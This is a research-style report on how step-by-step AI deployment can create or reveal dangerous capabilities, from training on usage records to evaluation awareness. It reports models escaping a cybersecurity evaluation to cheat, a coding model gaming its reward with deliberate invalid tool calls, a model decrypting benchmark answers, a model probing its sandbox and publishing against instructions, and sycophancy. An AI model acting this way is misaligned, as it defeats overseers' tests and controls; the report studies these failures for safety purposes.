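# How incremental deployment of AI systems affects the emergence of dangerous capabilities

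## What incremental deployment is and what counts as a dangerous capability

Incremental deployment means putting AI into use in steps. A developer may release one model and later a stronger one, open a model to a few customers before the general public, or let a model take on bigger jobs as its users come to trust it. The usual argument for this is that people can learn from small steps, since anything that goes wrong will do so on a small scale and the developer can fix it before going further.

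Deploying AI in small steps changes what it can do. Records of how people used one model can help train the next. Users find methods that the developer's testers missed, and a model that could once only answer questions is given free use of a computer. Some of the resulting abilities could do severe harm. Whether incremental deployment creates dangerous capabilities, reveals them in time, or does both depends on what people mean by "step", "dangerous" and "emerge", since each word is used in several ways.

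### Three kinds of step

The most familiar step in incremental deployment is from one model to its successor. Releasing a series of models, each shaped by what the developer learned from the last, is called iterative deployment. OpenAI took a step of this kind in the summer of 2026. For models at the level of its Sol model, it required close monitoring of training and testing that involved tools. On August 7, it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

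A developer can also open a single model to successively larger groups, which is called a staged release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6, the series that includes Sol, to about 20 partners approved by the US government in June 2026 and planned broader access within weeks, according to El Financiero's *¿Por qué Trump ‘restringió’ la nueva versión de Chat GPT 5?* (2026). The model stays the same as access widens, but a larger and more varied group of people experiments with it. OpenAI conceded at the time that no evaluation can cover every product configuration, multi-stage attack or real workflow.

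Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. Developers do not always control how quickly a system moves between these levels. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them has the model. Some steps toward wider access are irreversible because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

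The remaining kind of step gives a system larger tasks and wider permissions. OpenAI's researchers do some of their own work with the company's coding agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. This is internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff for real work, before or without release to outsiders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 those researchers were giving agents longer and more complex jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, estimated that agents' success on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October. Some of that rise presumably came from newer models. The kinds of step overlap in practice, and developers divide the path in their own ways. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier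 AI risk* (2026) has three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment), with a safety review before each move between stages.

### How a model gets its abilities and how people look for them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing power. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights as the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

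Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset to fit a model to a purpose. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automated check, such as whether a piece of code works. Developers often keep training a model after release, and Bengio and colleagues observe that capabilities can then accumulate from one round to the next.

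An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after deployment. Its result depends on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. A poor score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

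A red team is a group of people or models that the developer assigns to adversarial search, which means deliberately looking for inputs or situations in which a model shows a dangerous capability or behaviour. Unlike the many evaluations that run a fixed set of tasks, a red team can follow up whatever looks promising.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It can substantially improve the model's performance without changing its weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for weaker ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, and accuracy rose as the stronger models revised them. The changes that helped were mostly ordinary, careful engineering, such as making sure that software could reliably read the chosen answer.

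### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if used, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. The list includes cyber-offence, manipulation and weapons acquisition. It also includes situational awareness, which does no harm by itself but covers evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. That ability would help a model that was trying to evade human oversight.

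Developers work with shorter lists. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas met that standard in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Astra raised concern at the Critical level.

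Whether a skill is dangerous also depends on who gets it. The test in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is whether the skill materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. In one study that the guide covers, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing the multistage laboratory work. Someone with a written protocol but no materials or laboratory skills is still far from producing a virus, while a well-equipped laboratory with the same protocol may be much closer.

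Wider access can therefore make an ability dangerous without any change to the model. The first 20 customers may not include anyone who wants to do harm and lacks only what the model supplies, but millions of users may include such a person.

What a model can do is different from what it tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing the first with dangerous-capability evaluations and the second with alignment evaluations. A model that helps a criminal write malware is dangerous, even though it is doing what its user wants. If a model breaks its instructions in a clumsy attempt to be helpful, it is misaligned but may be harmless. The two problems can also occur together. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

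Shevlane and colleagues recommend a strict rule of thumb, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. This seems like the right starting point, because a model's behaviour can shift with the user, the instructions or a little fine-tuning, so good behaviour so far is only a weak guarantee. For the same reason, months of ordinary use are better evidence of how a model tends to behave with its current users than of the limits of its abilities.

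### Three senses of "emergence"

Writers on AI often speak of capabilities "emerging", and at least three different events go by that name.

A model can gain abilities in training that nobody specifically trained it for. OpenAI trained its 2019 language model GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The text contained many natural demonstrations of other tasks, and the model could summarise and translate in a rudimentary way. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up.

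Somebody may also discover an ability that a model already had. Until then, it is a latent capability. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 could summarise and translate without fine-tuning when prompted in the right way. Training had produced the ability to summarise before a prompt revealed it. OpenAI's own staff discovered it before release, but once a model is public, anyone can discover a latent capability, and the gap between training and discovery can be much longer.

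Other abilities exist only when a model works with tools, people or other models. In research published in August 2026, scientists used genomic language models, which work on DNA sequences instead of words, to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that were viable, according to CSIS. The models could not have made a virus without filtering software, DNA synthesis and expert staff.

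These events roughly match the kinds of step. A successor model brings new training, wider access brings more people who might discover something, and larger tasks and permissions bring new combinations. A developer who shows that a new model gained no worrying capabilities in training therefore still knows rather little about what users will find in the model or build around it.

### GPT-2 and the argument over caution

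The idea of releasing language models in steps for safety goes back to GPT-2. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. In May it adopted "staged release", which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models over time. It published a version with 355 million parameters and shared two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. It published a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. People now mostly use "staged release" to mean opening one model to wider and wider groups. The largest GPT-2 fits that sense too, since partners had it about six months before the public did.

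OpenAI did learn from releasing GPT-2 in stages. It reported that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it could delay wider access only for a limited time. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was an encouraging but easy trial of the method, because a model that could write only a page or so of coherent text posed few severe dangers.

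OpenAI gave a different account of the episode in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work about as well as they can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which is how OpenAI said it had handled GPT-2. It had since come to see progress as continuous. On this later view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." OpenAI added that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

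Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2019 announcement, objected publicly. He wrote that GPT-2 "was released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step", and that the caution had not rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) also reported his larger worry that the new account set up a burden of proof under which a developer keeps shipping unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

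The record supports Brundage's account of OpenAI's motives. The dangers that OpenAI listed in February 2019 were misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing, which were all near-term and didn't depend on a jump to AGI. His summary does simplify the timeline. In February the company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release in May as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. Still, by the end of 2019 OpenAI had cautiously carried out something much like what it would later call iterative deployment. GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence that caution conflicts with learning from use.

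People separately dispute whether progress is continuous enough for such lessons to carry over. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, made the simpler complaint to Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. Like OpenAI, he was talking about capabilities that deployment reveals, and hardly anyone in the exchange discussed whether deployment might create new ones.

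This report addresses two questions. The first is how incremental deployment produces dangerous capabilities, whether by supplying training data, by giving more people the chance to discover what a model can do, or by combining the model with other systems in new ways. The second is whether incremental deployment makes people more or less likely to find those capabilities before they cause harm.

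## How the records of one deployment train the next model

People who use a model leave records, such as conversations, code, plans and thumbs-up clicks. Some of those records end up in the training data of later models. If the people who pass them on keep mostly the outputs that worked, the later model trains on better behaviour than the earlier one usually produced, and may be able to do things the earlier one couldn't.

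Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, studied this loop in isolation. They start by observing that people tend to share a model's output when it is right. A programmer who gets working code from a chatbot may add it to a public codebase, but usually throws broken code away. A developer who later scrapes the web for training data will therefore collect more of the successes. This curation can affect the next model even if nobody meant it as training.

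### The loop in steps

In the experiment, planning puzzles and a program that checks the answers took the place of users. One of the puzzles was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can push a box but never pull it, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck there for good. Suppose that a model can usually solve puzzles with one box and hardly ever solves puzzles with two. The loop then runs as follows:

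1. Give the current model every task in the set, easy and hard together, and record its reasoning and its proposed plan. Researchers call this record a trace.
2. Run each plan through the checker and discard the traces whose plans fail.
3. Add the valid traces to a pool that already holds the valid traces of all earlier generations.
4. Where the pool has several traces for the same task, keep the one with the shortest plan. If there is a tie, keep the one with the least reasoning.
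5. Fine-tune a model on the pool. The result is the next generation, which goes back to step 1.

Corrêa and colleagues use Sokoban to illustrate how successive models come to solve harder tasks. The first model solves mostly one-box puzzles. Fine-tuning on those solutions makes the next model more reliable at the basic moves, so it solves a few two-box puzzles. Those solutions are added to the training data, and a later model may then be able to solve three-box puzzles. Nobody has to sort the puzzles by difficulty, because a model can only add solutions to puzzles it solves at least occasionally.

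The paper is slightly inconsistent about step 5. It first describes fine-tuning each generation from the one before, but in the details of the experiment, the researchers went back to the original model every time and trained it on the whole pool. If the second account is right, each generation passed things on to the next only through the records, not through its weights.

### Why this amounts to reinforcement learning

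Fine-tuning a model to imitate successful attempts pushes it in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Let x be a task and y a trace. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model, with its current weights, produces y when given x. The reward R(x, y) is 1 if the checker accepts the trace and 0 if it doesn't. The model's average reward, J, is the share of tasks it solves.

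REINFORCE, a standard method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, raises J by following its gradient, ∇J. This is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases J fastest:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

E stands for the average over tasks and over the model's own outputs, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the trace y more likely. Each trace therefore pulls the weights toward producing that trace again, with a strength equal to its reward. In practice, one estimates the average from N sampled traces, numbered by i:

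∇J ≈ (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Every failed trace has a reward of 0 and drops out of the sum, which leaves only the N₊ successful ones.

Fine-tuning on the successful traces means lowering a loss, L, which is the average of −log π(y | x) over those N₊ traces. The gradient of L contains the same sum, with a minus sign and divided by N₊ instead of N. So:

∇J ≈ −(N₊/N) · ∇L

Gradient descent on L moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent on J. The steps differ only in length, by the factor N₊/N, the model's success rate.

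In this loop, whoever does the curation supplies the reward, R. Training rewards the next model for whatever led users to keep an output, such as correctness or flattery. This implicit reward is a standard of success that curation imposes on later models without anyone having written it down. Corrêa and colleagues worry that it could conflict with safety training by pushing the weights in the opposite direction, and that a bias in the checker could build up over generations.

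The match is exact only while the traces come from the model in training, and the pool also contains traces from older models. Suppose that a share λ of the pool comes from an older model, whose probabilities are π_old. A successful trace then counts with this weight instead of 1:

(1 − λ) + λ · π_old(y | x) / π(y | x)

Strictly, the ratio also needs scaling by the two models' success rates, which the published proof leaves out, but this makes no difference if the rates are equal. If half of the pool is old and both models succeed equally often, a solution that the older model was three times as likely as the new one to produce gets a weight of 2, and one that the older model would never have found gets 0.5. Older records thus pull the new model back toward solutions that it might otherwise lose, such as a neat way of handling one box. Failures get no weight, because the pool contains only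 valid traces.

Keeping only the shortest plan adds a criterion to the 1-or-0 reward in the proof, because a valid plan drops out of the pool as soon as any generation finds a shorter one. Corrêa and colleagues defend the rule as a stand-in for users' preference for simple solutions. They also tried keeping several examples per task and breaking ties at random, and both did worse.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) independently treats fine-tuning on successes as a reward-weighted method and explains why it is stable. Training raises the logarithm of the probability of successful outputs, which can never exceed 0, so there is a limit to how far it can push the model. Penalties for failure have no such limit and can wreck a model. Developers had already used several methods of this kind on purpose, including STaR (2022). Corrêa and colleagues further suggest that ordinary deployment could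 train models this way by accident.

### Five generations of planning

The experiment used Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters. Besides Sokoban, the tasks came from Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and Rovers, in which vehicles on Mars collect samples and images and send back their findings. Corrêa and colleagues trained a separate line of models for each domain, using 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty. The table shows the average number of tasks solved over three runs, alongside a comparison in which all traces, valid or not, went into the pool.

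| Domain | Original model | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 148.6 | 142.0 | 154.0 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 206.6 | 192.3 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 96.6 |
| Blocksworld, no curation | 52.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 79.3 |

Over five generations, the number of solved tasks rose by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban. The starting numbers were low, and the fifth generation still failed about 80% to 90% of the tasks. The models also became more consistent. The original model solved only one Rovers task in every one of its three runs, while the fifth generation solved 105.

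Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's successful plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often equally long, so the extra length came from solving harder tasks rather than adding unnecessary steps. The amount of reasoning changed little, so the gains can't be explained by the longer reasoning that often develops during training in other reinforcement learning work.

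Without curation, the model improved much less. By the fifth generation, the curated version solved 154.0 Blocksworld tasks and the uncurated one 79.3, although the curated version had trained on only 356 traces and the uncurated one on 4,017. (One sentence in the paper assigns both counts to the curated version, but the context makes clear that 4,017 belongs to the uncurated one.) The uncurated version still gained 27 tasks over the original model, roughly a quarter of the curated gain. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the uncurated version's gain to factors such as a better grasp of the puzzle notation, which a model can also learn from failed attempts.

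Some of the gain may be recall, since the researchers used the same 1,000 tasks for training and testing in every round. But memorisation is probably not the main explanation. The pool held at most one trace per task, so its 356 traces covered 356 different tasks, yet the fifth generation solved fewer than half that many. A model also had to solve a task once without help before its solution could enter the pool. Testing on new tasks would have better shown how far the skill carries over.

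### How far the result reaches

The gains slowed. After the third generation, the model made no progress on Rovers and very little on Blocksworld, though it was still improving on Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues continued to ten generations and saw smaller improvements after the fifth. The fixed set of tasks may partly explain this. Real users bring new and harder tasks as models improve, which would keep producing successes on tasks the models can only just do. The experiment used only a small model, so it is also unclear whether larger models would gain as much.

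The biggest difference from real life seems to be the perfect checker, a program that reliably decides whether a plan reaches the goal. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, show what can happen with a worse checker. They had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times, with feedback and scores from a second copy of the same model. The copy's scores stayed high, while human readers found that quality had dropped by the last revision. This is reward hacking, in which a system does well on the measure of success without doing well at what people wanted. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and it nearly vanished when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier drafts. The experiment didn't change any weights, but training on the highest-scoring essays would have passed the fault on to the next model.

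The planning experiment also did not measure any dangerous capability. It used Sokoban puzzles, and the result shows only that the loop can strengthen a general skill that dangerous tasks also need. The loop works when success is easy to recognise, so if deployment records feed a dangerous skill in this way, hacking is a likelier candidate than biology. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, often within minutes, whereas someone who asks for help with a biological protocol may wait weeks to learn whether it works. People who succeed at hacking have little reason to publish their methods, but the developer may still hold records of their sessions.

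A well-known result points the opposite way. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on the planning study, and other researchers repeatedly trained models on the outputs of earlier models. The outputs became less varied, the unusual ones disappeared, and the models eventually broke down, which is called model collapse. The crucial difference from the planning study is that the researchers kept all the outputs, good or bad.

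Corrêa and colleagues saw no sign of collapse in ten generations, but they don't know whether curation prevents it or only delays it. Their experiment was a fairly weak test, because even the uncurated version finished above its starting point, and damage to the weights could not build up if the researchers did return to the original model each time. Curation itself also removes some variety, because keeping only the shortest plan for each task discards every other way of solving it.

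### What developers say they train on

Developers train on records of use but give few details. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex to train its models, including Astra, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. OpenAI also generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI already used a subset of ChatGPT conversations for fine-tuning, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

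Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists, as training data for Claude Opus 5, chats and coding sessions from users who agreed to share them or who sent feedback. Anthropic may also include data from its employees' use of internal models, and it used synthetic data from models that were not on the market. A model can therefore influence its successors without being released. Google also trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps.

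By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from business customers or software developers who use its programming interface, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This probably keeps a good deal of demanding professional work out of the training data.

Records can also take the indirect route that Corrêa and colleagues had in mind, through the public web. The web pages that OpenAI's crawler collected for Astra run up to May 2026, by which time a lot of online text and code came from earlier models. (What a model learns from text *about* earlier models is a separate matter, which comes up in the next section.)

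None of these summaries shows how much of the training data came from use, how the developer selected it, or what difference it made. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades the summaries, gave Astra's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It found no summary for 46 models that seemed to need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The leading developers clearly have everything the loop requires, but outsiders can't tell how strong the loop is.

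### When users do the selecting

The best evidence on how users' choices affect a model comes from chatbots. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022 and asked users for permission to share their conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues drew on about 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months, along with users' feedback on the replies, to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). Human raters judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% of the old one's.

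The raw feedback was an unreliable guide to the quality of replies. About 30% of the people who talked to the bot were hostile or were trying to trick it. Crowdworkers looked at replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and judged 45.8% of them to be good. Thumbs-up clicks were only slightly informative, since the crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the replies that users liked and 82.5% of those that got no feedback. Meta's researchers therefore used the crowdworkers' judgements alongside the feedback to train a separate model that scored replies.

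Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used records from the same chatbot to test what happens when replies are chosen for the reactions users give without thinking. They trained programs to predict various reactions, had a smaller BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies, and picked the one with the best predicted reaction. When they chose replies by whether the user was likely to respond at all, controversial replies rose from 17.0% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9.0% to 12.5%. The researchers suggest that provoking people is one way to get them to answer. When they chose replies by whether the user was likely to respond with joy and at some length, controversial replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6.0%. They did not retrain the chatbot, so the differences came entirely from the rule for choosing among its replies.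 This is probably the clearest demonstration that a rule that looks harmless can reward behavior nobody would have chosen to reward.

OpenAI had the same kind of trouble on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traced this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't show that the clicks alone would have caused the problem.

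The update differs from the planning loop because OpenAI deliberately included the clicks in the reward. Nobody at OpenAI decided to reward agreement, but rewarding the clicks implicitly rewarded agreement too.

OpenAI's test of the update had a similar flaw. Before the launch, it gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their clicks, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, but the test could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured success in much the same way as the new reward did. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on April 25, saw by April 27 that something was wrong, and began to restore the old version the next day. Wide use revealed the problem within days, after the small trial had missed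 it, but by then the whole user base had the update.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Meta, describes such a loop continuing through 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta filtered the new conversations, had people compare replies, trained scoring models on the results, and used those models to train the next version. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The best raised activity among active users by 19.4% in a week-long test.

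Version 12 was the exception. A scoring model trained on user traffic rated its replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but activity among active users fell by 2.9%. Training had led version 12 to produce replies that the scoring model could not score reliably. Version 12 also used far too many emojis. Meta now treats a very high rate as a warning and tries to keep it below 65%.

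In this loop, recent records were more useful than older ones. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations from the latest version and the other on conversations from earlier versions. The first produced 10.6% more activity among active users. Older records may help a model keep its skills, as they did in the planning experiment, but here they were less useful for finding what the current model needed to improve. A loop like this improves whatever the selection rewards, but other abilities can decline. The focus on engagement seems to have weakened the model's mathematics. By version 7, still before the public launch, its score on a test of hard mathematics had dropped to 50.5%, from 68.0% for the model that Meta started with.

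### Training on the records of agents

Chatbots are a long way from dangerous capabilities, but coding agents are closer because they plan and act through tools, and parts of their work are easy to check. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each round, Cursor turns billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from real use into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights and runs a set of tests. It can release a new version about every five hours.

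In the one reported comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small next to the doubling and tripling in the planning experiment, but Composer was already a capable product, and the training process can repeat several times a day.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so that the failure would not count against it. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. It found the second through monitoring and fixed it by changing the reward.

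Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulations, but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will notice it. The second claim seems right for broken code, but is less convincing when users like the fault, as many did with GPT-4o, or can't see it, as with a security hole in a program that otherwise runs well.

Most of Composer's interactions are currently short, and feedback arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer stretches, with users returning every few hours or less often. Users would then provide fewer judgements to learn from, but each would be about a finished piece of work, making the feedback much closer to the checker's in the planning experiment.

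## What later models learn about the world and about being tested

Later models also learn facts about earlier ones, such as where they failed, how developers tested them and which methods worked. Sometimes such a fact is the one thing a model lacked to carry out a dangerous task. Other facts help a model recognise when it is being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

### How knowledge passes between deployments

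Later models learn much of this from their training text. Developers publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and test results, and journalists and researchers write about whatever goes wrong. Astra, whose web data run up to May 2026, could have learned about almost any AI incident that people had discussed online by then. This route is slow because new facts reach models only in the next round of training.

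Memory is quicker, because a scaffold can save notes from one session and supply them in the next, so the model doesn't have to work the same thing out twice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access. With a saved note about the weakness, a later session might have needed only minutes.

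A model with access to the live web doesn't need notes to recognize a test and find its answers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. According to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*, the model noticed that a question was oddly specific, guessed that it came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and then found and decrypted the answers. When Anthropic later improved its checks, it flagged 11 more unintended solutions in the version of the test that used several agents. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved 8 of them. The overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

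A deployed model can also learn from what another model has published. OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It came up with PowerCool, a new schedule for shrinking the weight updates toward the end of training. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub.

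OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already seen it and used its method. Six successive record entries cite it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the speedrun. Opus found the OpenAI model's submission, built on it and credited it.

Opus 4.7 needed no retraining to use the idea, which passed from one company's model to another's even though OpenAI had tried to withdraw it. It is unclear how much of the later progress came from PowerCool, since entrants may have made other changes too. The transfer was easy to trace because Opus cited its source. An agent that used the idea without citing it would have left much less evidence.

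### When knowledge is the missing ingredient

PowerCool was useful to Opus 4.7 because Opus could already do everything else the task required, which was to write training code, run it and interpret the results. A better way to train a small model is harmless in itself, but OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as a possible source of severe harm.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes a more worrying case. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating. The documents made the model better at cheating but didn't make it misaligned by themselves. Reinforcement learning then turned the cheating into a habit.

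Knowledge is much less useful when practical skill, materials or access is missing. In the laboratory trial where access to AI models made no significant difference, many participants presumably lacked hands-on experience more than information. A model that knows how to attack a system can't do so without a connection to it.

Hacking is probably more like the speedrun than the laboratory. An agent that can already write and run attack code may need only a description of a newly found flaw and a target it can reach over the internet. A very small addition to what the model knows can then let it carry out an attack that an evaluation a month earlier would have correctly found it couldn't.

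### How text about AI changes later models

Text about AI in the training data may also affect how a model tends to behave. Models learn from it what an AI assistant is like, and much of it, from science fiction to safety research, depicts AI systems that deceive people or seek power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled experiment on whether such text makes models behave worse.

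Researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would always help with many different goals, for example by letting the AI avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations like the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles and similar material, but not the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

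| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to make a model somewhat worse, since removing it improved results on both sets of questions. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the model only slightly worse, and only on the questions those documents covered. Examples of AI behaving well had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

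Further training as an assistant narrowed the differences. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Even the model trained with extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

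Adding good examples only at the very end of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time when the examples came only at the end, and 13.2% when they appeared throughout, which took roughly ten times as much synthetic text. A developer who updates an existing model with recent text could therefore shift its behaviour noticeably, on purpose or by accident.

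The experiment measured choices on a quiz, and these models were too weak to carry out most of the actions they chose. The researchers also trained each version only once and did not use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which leading developers now rely on.

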